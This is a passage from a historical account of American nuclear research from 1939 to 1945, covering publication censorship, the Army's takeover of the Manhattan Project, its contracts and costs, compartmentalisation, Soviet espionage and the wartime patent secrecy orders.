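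The journals kept to this arrangement. *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, a paper by Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues on the discovery of plutonium, reached the *Physical Review* on 28 January 1941. The journal published it in 1946 with a note giving the date of receipt and explaining that the authors had voluntarily withheld it. According to APS News (2024), Tate sent a group of withheld papers for publication on 5 March 1946. Despite the delay, Seaborg and McMillan received credit for their work on elements heavier than uranium, sharing the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

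No law required anyone to take part, but 237 journals were cooperating within a year, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

The military situation had changed many minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Germany was defeating France, and French and British physicists had already stopped publishing, so Americans could delay their papers without the risk that physicists in Paris would publish the same discovery first.

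The new scheme was also easier to run. Szilard had needed every laboratory to agree, whereas Breit mainly needed the consent of editors, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office. The request now came from the country's leading scientific body. Before long there was also less to censor. Smyth writes that war work absorbed most of the country's physicists, and that the number of papers sent to the committee fell almost to zero. Some of the silence therefore came about because the government had hired the physicists who would have written the papers.

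The scheme was largely the physicists' own work. Weart says the government took no part, but Briggs, a federal official, sat on the uranium subcommittee while running Roosevelt's uranium committee. As the physicists' voluntary censorship emptied the journals, American nuclear scientists came to depend on Briggs's government committee, which the National Academies say became their only way to exchange information.

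### What the silence gave away

The censorship itself was not secret. *Time* reported during the war that the National Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the missing papers. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's biography of him, he came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin urging him to resume research and build an atomic bomb. The Soviet authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after their intelligence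 services confirmed the Western project.

The Soviet programme had other causes besides the letter. Soviet spies had their own evidence, and another physicist, Maslov, had already written to the Soviet defence commissar in February 1941, urging him to organise military work on atomic energy. The censorship helped reveal that someone was making measurements, but it kept the results secret. Flerov could not learn from missing articles how to build a reactor, and Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon as a moderator.

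Szilard had interpreted the German silence similarly. In April 1940 he drafted a letter asking Joliot to reconsider a joint policy on publication, citing reports that Germany had stopped publishing uranium papers and was working in secret.

### The scientists asked first

The Navy had wanted control of radio for years, and American Marconi had resisted. With fission, the physicists themselves sought secrecy and government involvement before officials showed much interest in either. Smyth attributes this largely to a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard, and explains that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realised what needed doing. When Fermi described the possibilities to the Navy in March 1939, its officers only asked him to keep them informed.

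Szilard even used the threat of publication to get the government's attention. Early in 1940 he told Einstein that he would publish his reactor calculations unless the government asked him not to and acted on uranium. Einstein put the warning in a letter that was forwarded to Roosevelt, and the uranium committee met again that April.

The refugees who had asked for secrecy found that it could also exclude them. Briggs at first wanted to hold the April meeting without Szilard or Fermi, on the grounds that the matter was secret, even though they were doing the research. Breit left Szilard out of his circle of reviewers because of prejudice against him. In June, by Szilard's account, the chairman of a new technical group told its members that it would dissolve at the end of its first meeting, because if the research failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent so much on the advice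 of people who were not long-standing citizens. Szilard and Fermi were not citizens, and Wigner had become one only recently. Wigner wrote to the uranium committee's chairman, politely offering to help the government with any defence work except uranium.

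## How the atomic bomb became an Army project, 1939–1945

Between October 1939 and May 1943, control of American uranium research passed from university physicists to the US Army. President Roosevelt and his officials gradually expanded the government's role, usually after new evidence reached them, and funding grew from $6,000 to about $2 billion. The Army hired universities and companies under contract, seizing almost no existing industry. It paid for plants of a kind nobody had built before and restricted what nearly everyone on the project could know.

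### From $6,000 to the first contracts

Alexander Sachs, an economist and unofficial adviser to Roosevelt, brought him Einstein's letter on 11 October 1939. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium now looked probable and that very powerful bombs were conceivable. He also believed that the German government was supporting the research. Roosevelt worried at first about finding the money, but over breakfast the next morning he agreed to act. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Energy Department's official history (Gosling, 2010), Roosevelt thought the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have such a weapon.

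Nobody had yet sustained a chain reaction, and Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb", so Roosevelt's commitment was small. His Uranium Committee consisted of Lyman Briggs and one ordnance officer each from the Army and the Navy. It recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, and in February 1940 the two services provided $6,000 for materials.

By the time the committee met in April 1940, physicists had shown that the part of natural uranium that slow neutrons split was uranium-235, a rare isotope that makes up only 0.7% of the metal. News had also come that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was now reserved for uranium research. Soon afterwards, the carbon measurement that Fermi had agreed not to publish made a reactor look feasible. In June the committee's scientific advisers asked for about $140,000 for experiments. The first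 contract, with Columbia University that November, was for $40,000.

By then Roosevelt had moved the work to a new agency. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, a private research body, wanted scientists to organise research for the war he expected the United States to join. In June 1940, with France about to fall, Roosevelt approved his plan in less than ten minutes. Bush's National Defense Research Committee took over the Uranium Committee and removed its military members. Bush also barred foreign-born scientists from membership. This first real transfer of control therefore moved uranium research from the armed forces to American scientists working for the government.

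Bush was not yet convinced that uranium mattered to the war. By November 1941, according to Smyth's official report, the government had approved 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. Bush had asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent review in the spring of 1941. A panel under the physicist Arthur Compton replied in May that a bomb could not be ready before 1945, and a second report in July contained no promise of immediate applications.

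### The British report

The Compton panel had considered only bombs that used slow neutrons. Such a bomb would fail because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had realized early in 1940 that fast neutrons would split nearly pure uranium-235 quickly enough to avoid this. They calculated that a pound or two of the metal might be enough. The figure was much too low, but previous estimates had been in tons, which no aircraft could have carried.

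The British government set up a committee, codenamed MAUD, to study whether an atomic bomb could be built. In July 1941 it reported that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that one could be ready in about two years.

Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, saw a draft that month, but the American physicists doing the research did not. Briggs had put the report away without showing it to them, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a study of what the bomb's history might teach developers of other powerful technologies. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley about the results, and Lawrence began pressing for a bigger effort. Conant had wanted to shelve uranium research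 until after the war, but in September he changed his mind. He told Lawrence and Compton that if such a weapon was possible, "we must do it first" (quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward*, 2014).

On 9 October 1941 Bush explained the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace. Roosevelt told him to speed up the research, but not to start production without further permission. He promised money from a special source and limited discussion of policy to six people: himself, Wallace, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, Bush and Conant. Bush then told the scientists that their job was to make the bomb and that they were not to suggest what to do with it.

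Historians disagree about whether this was the moment of decision. According to the physicist Cameron Reed, Hewlett and Anderson, who wrote the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, think it was. Popular accounts instead cite a handwritten note of January 1942 in which Roosevelt told Bush "OK", but he was only returning a report for Bush to keep in his safe. Gosling does not single out any one decision, and the funding history supports his view, since Roosevelt did not approve full-scale plants for another 14 months.

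A third Academy review in November broadly confirmed the British conclusions and estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. On 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Conant told the uranium section that the American government would make an "all out" effort to build a bomb.

It had done so on cost estimates that were far too low. The MAUD Committee had estimated that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. Ord calculates that the American uranium-235 plants cost more than 40 times as much. If anyone had known the real cost in 1941, Bush might have found it much harder to persuade the president.

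### The Army takes over

Bush's agencies could pay for research, but they could not build factories. In December 1941 he was already planning for the Army to take over when construction began. On 9 March 1942, he wrote to Roosevelt that a bomb would need less material and be more powerful than expected, and recommended giving the whole matter to the War Department that summer (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). He attached a list of 26 contracts worth about $2.6 million, of which companies held about $1.5 million and universities and a research institute held the rest. Roosevelt replied two days later that he had no objection, provided Bush was sure that the department could guarantee "absolute secrecy" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942).

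In May, Conant counted five ways of making the material for a bomb, all about equally likely to succeed. Taking all of them to production would cost about $500 million. The scientists could not tell which was best, and they feared that dropping the wrong method would cause a serious delay when Germany might already be ahead. Bush and Conant sent the president a plan to expand the work, and he approved it in June.

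The job went to the Army Corps of Engineers, which had construction experience and could keep the work under military security. In August 1942 the corps created the Manhattan Engineer District, with its first headquarters in New York. The officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a production site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, in command of the whole project. Groves had been hoping for a post overseas and thought the project would probably fail. Bush was no happier, and wrote "I fear we are in the soup!" after meeting him, as *Groves takes command* recounts.

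Groves acquired the Tennessee site within two days. On 1 December he instructed the chemical company DuPont to start on plants for making plutonium, although no reactor had ever worked. The first one ran the next day, when Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Roosevelt approved full-scale production plants on 28 December, based on a report that put the cost at $500 million.

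Scientists kept some formal influence. Bush chaired the Military Policy Committee, which set the project's general direction, and Conant was his alternate. A general and an admiral also sat on the committee, and Groves carried out its decisions. Bush's agency also held the research contracts until 1 May 1943. Smyth writes that the Army had complete control after that.

### Contracts instead of seizure

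The government could not take over an atomic industry in 1942 as it had taken over the railways in 1917, because none existed yet. Groves needed companies' engineers and their experience of building large plants, and he could get both by signing contracts.

Most of these followed a pattern called contractor operation, in which the government owns a plant or laboratory and a company or university runs it. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the engineering firm Stone & Webster built an electromagnetic separation plant called Y-12, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. The engineering company M. W. Kellogg set up a division, Kellex, to design a second plant there, K-25. Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, a Union Carbide company, ran the plant, according to the reference entry *Kellex Corporation*. Chrysler accepted a $75 million contract to make equipment for K-25 before anyone knew what the most important component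 would be made of. According to the Nuclear Museum, Chrysler's president said the government's word that the project was practicable was all the company needed.

DuPont took more persuading. In the autumn of 1942, Groves told its executives that no other company could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. They replied that a nuclear reactor was far outside their experience and that the project would drain their already scarce technical staff. DuPont accepted the job even though its engineers, after a week studying the research in Chicago, had judged that regular plutonium production in 1945 was possible but unlikely.

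According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a page by the Energy Department's historians, the government would pay all of DuPont's costs plus a fixed fee, which the company insisted on limiting to one dollar. After the First World War, critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" for its profits on explosives, and its directors wanted to avoid a repeat of that criticism. DuPont gave the government any patent rights arising from the work, and in return the government covered the company against any losses or liabilities.

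DuPont gave up a profit by accepting a fee of one dollar, but it took no financial risk and got authority that few contractors have. It demanded complete control over the plutonium plants, and the scientists in Chicago who had invented the process had to accept a subordinate role. DuPont was also free to leave. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement at Hanford, the plutonium site it ran in Washington state. The secretary of war pleaded with the company to stay, but it withdrew in 1946, as it had said it would.

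Compulsion played a minor part. The Army bought about 59,000 acres in Tennessee and removed the families who lived there. It also relied on priority orders, which the government ranked by rating. Ord dates the project's high AA-1 rating to September 1942, but the Army's own history, *General Priorities Program*, gives 1 July 1944. Officials had kept the overall rating level with other military construction to avoid attracting attention, and made special arrangements for urgent orders. A supplier to the bomb project therefore might not be able to tell from the priority rating that the job was unusual.

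Few people outside the project checked these arrangements. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled in *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview, Part 3* (Manhattan Project Voices) that he could approve contracts of up to $5 million himself, that larger ones needed Groves's approval, and that they did not formalise this rule until 1944. By Groves's count, only seven members of Congress officially knew about the bomb as it neared completion. Congress had been able to reject the Navy's radio monopoly during the First World War because Daniels had to ask for it in public, but it had no such opportunity with the Manhattan Project.

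### Where the money went

Ord puts the project's cost through August 1945 at $1.83 billion, including $76 million for the bombers and their crews. Gosling gives $2.2 billion, which probably includes some spending after the war. The project spent half of the money in 1944, about 0.4% of US gross domestic product that year. The total equaled nine days of American war spending.

In June 1944, the project's contractors employed a little over 125,000 people, about one in 500 of the country's workers. Conditions were bad and many people left, so perhaps 500,000 worked on it in total.

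Most of the money paid for making uranium-235 and plutonium. Ord's breakdown, which runs to the end of 1945, is as follows:

| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium-235 plants) | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium plant) | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and training | 4% |
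| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

Uranium-235 was expensive because it is chemically identical to the ordinary uranium around it. The engineers had to separate the two by weight, which differs by little more than 1%. K-25 pumped uranium gas through barriers with millions of tiny holes per square inch. The lighter atoms passed through slightly more easily, so each barrier enriched the gas a little, and the plant had to repeat the step many times. Y-12 sent a stream of charged uranium atoms past huge magnets, which bent the path of the lighter ones more sharply. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for the magnet coils. Neither method worked well enough alone, so late in the war the engineers fed the partly enriched product of one plant into the next.

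Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two. That made the plutonium route much cheaper. According to Ord, the uranium route cost about three times as much and produced fewer bombs.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that Robert Oppenheimer directed, is the best-known part of the project, but it and the other research together accounted for only 8% of the cost. That share understates the importance of the research, because a government with enough money could hire more construction workers but could not train many more first-rate physicists before the war ended. The United States had many such physicists partly because Hitler had driven so many out of Europe.

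### Keeping the workers in the dark

Groves compartmentalised the project, giving workers only the information they needed for their own tasks. Alex Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of the employees knew before Hiroshima that they were helping to make an atomic weapon, according to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of his history of nuclear secrecy. Many of the rest found out from the radio.

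The rule was meant to keep the work secret from Germany and Japan, but Groves also wanted to keep it from every other country, including the Soviet Union, then an ally. Secrecy was also useful at home, because the project's leaders feared that if too many politicians heard of the project, some would decide it was a waste of money.

The scientists' main objection was that compartmentalisation slowed them down. Szilard (1944) gave an example from Columbia University in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, his notes for a complaint he planned to make in person. From the autumn of 1940, the rules prevented free discussion between the group studying fission, which included Fermi and Szilard, and Harold Urey's group, which was studying how to separate uranium-235. The first group had made the relevant nuclear measurements and the second understood separation. Szilard wrote that neither group realised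 a small bomb was possible because they could not talk freely. The British physicists, who could discuss both subjects together, did realise it.

This charge is serious because the British discovery persuaded Bush and Roosevelt to act. But Ord's simpler explanation is that the Americans assumed a bomb would use slow neutrons and never checked. Both may be true, since a wrong assumption lasts longer when fewer people can question it.

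Szilard also complained about orders from people who did not understand the research. In September 1942 the Chicago scientists received a directive to stop work on any reactor cooling system that could not be producing plutonium by the spring of 1944. They disobeyed and kept developing water cooling, which DuPont adopted a few months later. Szilard was less reliable as a forecaster. He gave the water-cooled reactors at Hanford hardly better than even odds of running for a reasonable time, and K-25 no better than even odds of success, but both worked.

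Oppenheimer won an exception, telling Groves that technical progress required scientists to be able to talk across their specialities. He held regular meetings at Los Alamos where the heads of the research divisions shared their problems. The laboratory therefore had some of the project's most open discussion, even though it held the most sensitive information.

Compartmentalisation also made it harder for the scientists to influence how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan without first publishing detailed surrender terms and giving Japan the chance to accept them. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) points out that few people could consider signing because few knew about the bomb. At Oak Ridge the authorities stopped the petition from circulating, on the grounds that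 it implied that a usable weapon existed. Groves kept the petition until August, and it never reached Truman.

### What the spies passed on

The Soviet Union knew much more about the bomb than most of the people building it. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. Soviet intelligence therefore had the report's findings at about the same time as the American physicists Briggs had kept them from.

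Two of the most important later Soviet sources were at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, had been passing on British secrets before he arrived in August 1944 as part of a British team. Theodore Hall was a young American physicist. Both told the Soviets about implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with carefully shaped explosives. It was one of the hardest technical problems in the project. Hall described it in October 1944, and Fuchs supplied very detailed documents the following year. David Greenglass, a machinist who made parts for the explosives, also supplied information.

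Compartmentalisation keeps a secret from people outside a compartment, but it could not stop these men, because their work required the information they gave away. When the British arrested Fuchs in 1950, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission said that Fuchs "was in the middle". Groves also worried more about careless talk than about Soviet agents, and he knew that strict political tests would have excluded scientists he needed.

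Espionage usually is estimated to have saved the Soviet Union between one and two years. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, so without spies they might have tested it in 1950 or 1951. Ord cites the historian Richard Rhodes for the two-year figure. Rhodes reasons that the Soviets learned in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, and would otherwise have had to wait until the Americans published it in August 1945. On that reasoning, much of the gain came from information that reached Moscow before Fuchs or Hall arrived at Los Alamos.

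Soviet physicists had also believed that a reactor needed enriched uranium, which they could not make. Spies reported in 1943 that the British and Americans were planning to use natural uranium, and the Soviets soon worked out how to arrange it.

The Soviet programme was short of uranium as well as information. Its head thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. Soviet engineers could learn from stolen documents which methods worked, but they still had to find the ore and build the plants.

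### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb started the project and drove its early growth. Einstein and Szilard cited it in 1939, and it was why the project pursued every production method at once in 1942. The fear was reasonable, because the German army had begun nuclear research before the American government spent any money on it. In April 1942 a German experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, about three months before an American one did.

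But in June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a full programme, because they expected that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and would use labour and materials they needed for other weapons. German physicists carried on with small-scale reactor research but never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. The Americans had spent only about $15 million on their own project before Groves took over that September, so they spent more than 99% of the money after Germany had decided against a full programme.

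Ord nevertheless thinks the decision to race was reasonable. The Americans could not know what Germany would decide, and the worst outcome would have been for Hitler alone to have the bomb. Ord also argues that Germany could have afforded one, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But money was not the main obstacle. By Ord's own account, Germany was short of exceptional physicists, many of whom had fled and were working for the Allies.

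A more serious objection is that the Americans made little effort to find out. In his letter of March 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to get one. Ord finds it surprising that Britain and the United States did not spy much on the German project, although they repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied it with heavy water, which can be used instead of graphite in a reactor. Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe, did not establish until 1944 that Germany was far from having a bomb.

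In 1943 some leading American physicists, who knew little about German plans, were so worried that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material that they began working out how to make such a weapon themselves. But good intelligence would not necessarily have slowed the race. Ord points out that before 1942 it would have shown that the German programme had a head start, and the Americans would probably have hurried. If the Germans had learned in 1942 how much the Americans were planning to do, they would probably have expanded their own work.

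A much harsher view is that well-meaning scientists talked their government into racing an opponent who was not there, and that secrecy hid the mistake. On this view, the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps ten years, into the last days of one war and the beginning of a dangerous rivalry with Stalin. Einstein came close to this view himself when he said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

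The dates weaken part of this argument. Bush and Roosevelt committed to an all-out effort in December 1941, six months before Germany decided against one. The estimate of ten years is also little more than a guess. It assumes that without the fear of Hitler no government would have paid for a bomb until the mid-1950s. But the MAUD report would still have existed, and the United States would still have come out of the war with the Soviet Union as a rival. A later bomb would probably have been cheaper too. After the war, small teams in both countries developed centrifuges that separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the wartime methods.

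The harsher judgement is more convincing about the last year of the war, when the Americans learned that Germany had no bomb and continued the project anyway. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a secret memorandum that they might use a bomb against Japan, and that their countries should keep working together on atomic energy for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos late that year, when it became clear that there was no German bomb to deter. He is the only scientist known to have resigned for that reason.

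By then the project had other justifications, including ending the war with Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. The money already spent had also become a justification. In the spring of 1945 Szilard tried to persuade James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, that using the bomb would be a mistake. As Szilard remembered it, Byrnes answered that the government had spent two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money.

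## The bomb's patents and 11,000 secrecy orders on private inventors, 1940–1945

The Army paid companies and universities to develop the bomb and wanted the government to own whatever their scientists and engineers invented. It therefore secretly tried to obtain the patent rights to the whole field of atomic energy. Outside the bomb project, patent applicants kept ownership of their inventions, but the government could withhold the patent and forbid them to publish. The Patent Office issued more than 11,000 such secrecy orders between 1940 and 1945.

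### Patenting a secret weapon

A patent normally gives inventors a monopoly on their invention for some years in return for publishing a description of how it works. The publication requirement seems to make patents a poor fit for a secret weapon. But in his statement on the Hiroshima bomb, Secretary of War Henry Stimson said that officials had acted early to control patents so that the weapon would not fall into enemy hands. Picker (2014), a law professor, doubts this explanation, since a country willing to attack the United States would hardly respect its patents.

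The policy mostly targeted people on the American side. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* that it was partly meant to stop scientists and contractors from using ownership of their inventions to influence atomic policy. Officials also feared that a private inventor or a foreign scientist might patent something important first. French physicists had already applied for an American patent on a nuclear reactor, which prompted Vannevar Bush to start censoring atomic patents.

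Bush also believed that owning the patents would make international control of atomic energy easier after the war, according to a passage of Wellerstein's work quoted by IPBiz (2009). Congress had not yet passed a law on atomic energy, but patent law already gave owners a legal monopoly and allowed secrecy in wartime. Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008) therefore describes the policy as an improvised attempt at legal control. The policy looks inadequate now, but it mattered to administrators who had few other legal tools.

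In the summer of 1942, Roosevelt directed that patents should provide as much control of the bomb project as possible. The order appears in the Manhattan District's official history of its patent work (1946).

### How the government acquired the inventions

The government controlled patent rights mainly through a clause in each research contract. Bush's agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), had two standard versions. Under the "long form", contractors could patent what they invented and keep the title, while the government got a free licence for military purposes. Under the "short form", a government officer decided whether to apply for a patent and who would own it.

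After Roosevelt's directive, officials renegotiated the project's long-form contracts into short-form ones and backdated the change to the start of each contract. They argued that the government was giving contractors a great deal of technical information and that the inventions would be basic to the whole field. They made exceptions to the standard clauses for some contractors, including DuPont and General Electric. Turchetti (2006), in *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay*, adds that many scientists preferred their patents to go to the government rather than to private companies.

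Navy Captain Robert Lavender, an attorney, ran the patent operation. His staff read the project's technical reports and laboratory notebooks to find inventions. The central office in Washington searched earlier patents and decided whether each invention was worth an application. If so, patent staff in the field wrote the application and sent it to Washington for filing.

A patent office opened at Los Alamos in July 1943. It told scientists to record their discoveries in workbooks that could later serve as legal evidence. Staff leaving the laboratory for good had to appear before the patent officers and declare that they had no unrecorded inventions. Scientists generally assigned their rights for a symbolic dollar. WVIA's *The Rush to Patent the Atomic Bomb* reports that the physicist Philip Morrison told Wellerstein he never received his dollar.

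By the end of 1946 Lavender's division had registered about 5,600 inventions in 493 classes of technology. It had approved about 2,100 of them for patent applications and filed more than 1,700 applications, most in the United States and the rest in Britain and Canada. Its work covered 2,424 contracts and subcontracts.

The American applications went into a vault at the Patent Office, where nobody examined them. Even so, the arrangement conflicted with Groves's compartmentalisation, because a patent application has to explain an invention clearly enough for another engineer to make it. Some officials also worried that spies would submit applications as a test, since a secrecy order would suggest that the government was interested in the subject. Apparently no spy tried this.

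Lavender also advised the Patent Office on which outside applications to keep secret. His staff could therefore have read outsiders' ideas and put them into the government's own applications. According to the Manhattan District's history, separate technical aides examined the outside applications and Lavender's staff never saw them, but that history was based on his own division's files.

The government kept some of the applications secret for decades. The physicist Donald Hornig designed a switch to fire the 32 explosive charges of the plutonium bomb almost simultaneously. The government applied for the patent in November 1945 and received it in 1976. Another application, filed in September 1945, covered a chemical test used in enriching uranium. Officials renewed its secrecy order every year until 2003, and the patent was issued in 2004.

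Wellerstein thinks the patents had practically no effect on history. In 1946 Congress passed a law revoking private patents on atomic weapons, which gave the government much of the control that Lavender had been acquiring one invention at a time.

### Szilard gives up the reactor

The contract clauses did not cover inventions that scientists had made before the government began paying them. Leo Szilard's work on the chain reaction, which he had partly financed with borrowed money, was among these. On 4 December 1942, two days after the first reactor ran, a military administrator asked him to apply for a patent. Szilard first wanted to know how the government would treat inventions that predated its support, and the project's leaders sent him to Lavender.

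Szilard wanted compensation, but Wellerstein emphasises that Szilard also hoped to use his rights to gain more say in how the project was run. The dispute lasted into the following summer, and according to UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Manhattan Project*, his employment was terminated in August 1943 until the matter was settled. Groves told him to assign his rights or leave the project. Szilard decided he would have even less influence from outside, and signed.

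The War Department paid Szilard $15,417.60 for his inventions from before November 1940. According to his biographer William Lanouette, whom Turchetti cites, this covered only his expenses and the customary dollar, and Szilard thought the chain-reaction patent alone was worth much more. In 1955 he complained that the government had pressured him. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the project, refused to pay more, saying that the negotiations had been long and that he had had his own lawyer. Both accounts can be true, because a lawyer could have done little about the threat to exclude Szilard from the work he cared about.

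In May 1955, more than ten years after applying, the government received the patent on the reactor that Szilard and Enrico Fermi had invented. Fermi was also involved in a longer dispute over a patent that the government did not own.

### Fermi's group waits for its money

In 1934 Fermi and his colleagues in Rome discovered that paraffin and other substances containing hydrogen slow neutrons down, which makes nuclear reactions more likely. They applied for an American patent the next year, mainly to cover the production of radioactive materials. The Patent Office granted it on 2 July 1940, the day after the new secrecy law took effect. The patent became much more valuable because the wartime reactors depended on slow neutrons.

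The patent's owners could not easily take advantage of its increased value. Gabriello Giannini, a New York businessman, was handling the patent for the inventors. Two of them, Fermi and Emilio Segrè, were at Los Alamos and believed that telling Giannini why the patent had become more valuable would violate the Espionage Act. In 1944 Fermi would have accepted about $450,000 for an outright sale, but Lavender made no offer. In October 1945, after the bomb had become public, Bush and Giannini agreed on about $900,000.

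The payment did not come, and the 1946 atomic energy law gave responsibility to the new commission, which did not issue rules for such claims until June 1948. That October the group asked for $1 million, plus $100,000 a year until the patent expired in 1957.

Bennett Boskey, a lawyer for the commission, answered that the slow-neutron method was not essential to making material for bombs. He also argued that the peace treaty with Italy weakened the claims of inventors who were still Italian citizens. He pointed out that Fermi sat on the commission's advisory committee and that the law restricted claims by government employees. The Justice Department cleared Fermi of any crime but agreed that he had a conflict of interest.

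In August 1950 Giannini and the group's lawyer tried to force a settlement by suing for $10 million, a figure that Fermi thought would turn the public against them. Less than a month later Bruno Pontecorvo, one of the inventors, fled to the Soviet Union. The others then wanted to settle quickly. In 1953 the commission paid $300,000 for the patent, a third of what Bush had agreed to. Each inventor except Pontecorvo received about $28,000 after tax.

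The discoverers of plutonium did better. Glenn Seaborg's group had done most of its basic research at Berkeley before it had a government contract, so it was unclear who owned the work. The University of California also claimed the patents, although most of its governing board did not know what the patents covered. In 1955 the commission gave Seaborg and his three co-inventors $100,000 each. According to Turchetti, the commission paid for only these two sets of patents and rejected every other claim.

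The project's secrecy weakened the inventors' position. In February 1946 Lavender told senators that inventors who refused the government's price could go to court, but could not get the facts about the government's equipment needed to prove their case. In Britain, by contrast, two of the French reactor inventors, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, had bargained successfully. They assigned their patents in return for salaries more than double their previous pay and a promise of 14% of any profits.

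Turchetti also questions who benefited from the American monopoly. The commission bought the rights cheaply and could then license the technology to companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse. Public ownership therefore cost the scientists more than it cost large firms, although it also prevented those firms from earning royalties on their own new atomic patents.

### How a secrecy order worked

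Most inventors restricted by the wartime patent system had no connection with the bomb. On 1 July 1940, soon after the fall of France, Congress revived a power it had created in the First World War. The law allowed the commissioner of patents to keep an invention secret and withhold its patent if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". In 1942 Congress extended the power for as long as the country was at war.

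Gross (2022) reconstructs the review procedure from government records in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. Each new application went to one of 65 examining divisions. A division head who thought an application concerned national defence passed it to a special office, later called the War Division. Staff from the War Department, the War Production Board, OSRD and the Petroleum Administration for War could review it there. A War Production Board reviewer described asking whether an invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the application could help the enemy.

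One agency's recommendation was enough for a secrecy order. The Patent Office then stopped examining the application and sent the applicant a standard letter that warned against disclosing the invention and suggested offering it to the government. If the government used the invention, the owner could seek compensation, but only after receiving a patent. The letter did not mention any way to appeal.

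At first, an inventor who broke a secrecy order could lose only the patent rights. A year later Congress added up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It also barred Americans from seeking foreign patents without permission, whether or not they had received a secrecy order. The National Cash Register Company stood to lose its British rights to an invention because the American order forbade it to pursue the patent application needed to keep them.

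Lifting an order was much harder than imposing one. All four agencies had to agree, which took between two and six months, and an official at the time described a "natural tendency" toward caution. Some agencies did review their decisions, and by September 1945 the Patent Office had lifted nearly all of the 1,700 orders that the War Production Board had recommended. Inventors could also ask to share a secret invention with reliable people who needed to develop or manufacture it.

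Army records show 11,182 orders up to 14 June 1945, roughly one for every 25 applications. Some fields were affected far more than others. Gross calculated the shares below from the patents the office eventually granted.

| Field | Applications ordered secret, 1939–1945 | Highest share in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactions | 75% | 91% |
| Cryptography | 45% | 71% |
| Radar | 38% | 61% |
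| Synthetic resins and rubber | 29% | 62% |
| Hydrocarbon chemistry, including fuel | 26% | 52% |

Radar, rubber and fuel had large civilian markets, so secrecy orders in these fields affected ordinary business as well as weapons. Some patent applicants worked under government research contracts, but many others had no government customer.

The programme ended quickly. On 30 August 1945 Casper Ooms, the new commissioner of patents, called the agencies together to discuss lifting the orders. The War Department wanted to keep some of them, so the agencies got 90 days to list exceptions. On 30 November the Patent Office cancelled the rest. Fewer than 800 remained at year's end, most of them on nuclear energy, which OSRD had made sure to exempt from cancellation.

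### What secrecy cost the companies

Because so many orders ended on the same day, Gross could study their effects. He combined records of nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979 with the files of three wartime agencies. In those files he identified 8,475 secret applications, about three-quarters of the total, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most had stayed secret after the war. He also found 13,131 patents to use for comparison, which officials had considered for secrecy but decided not to restrict.

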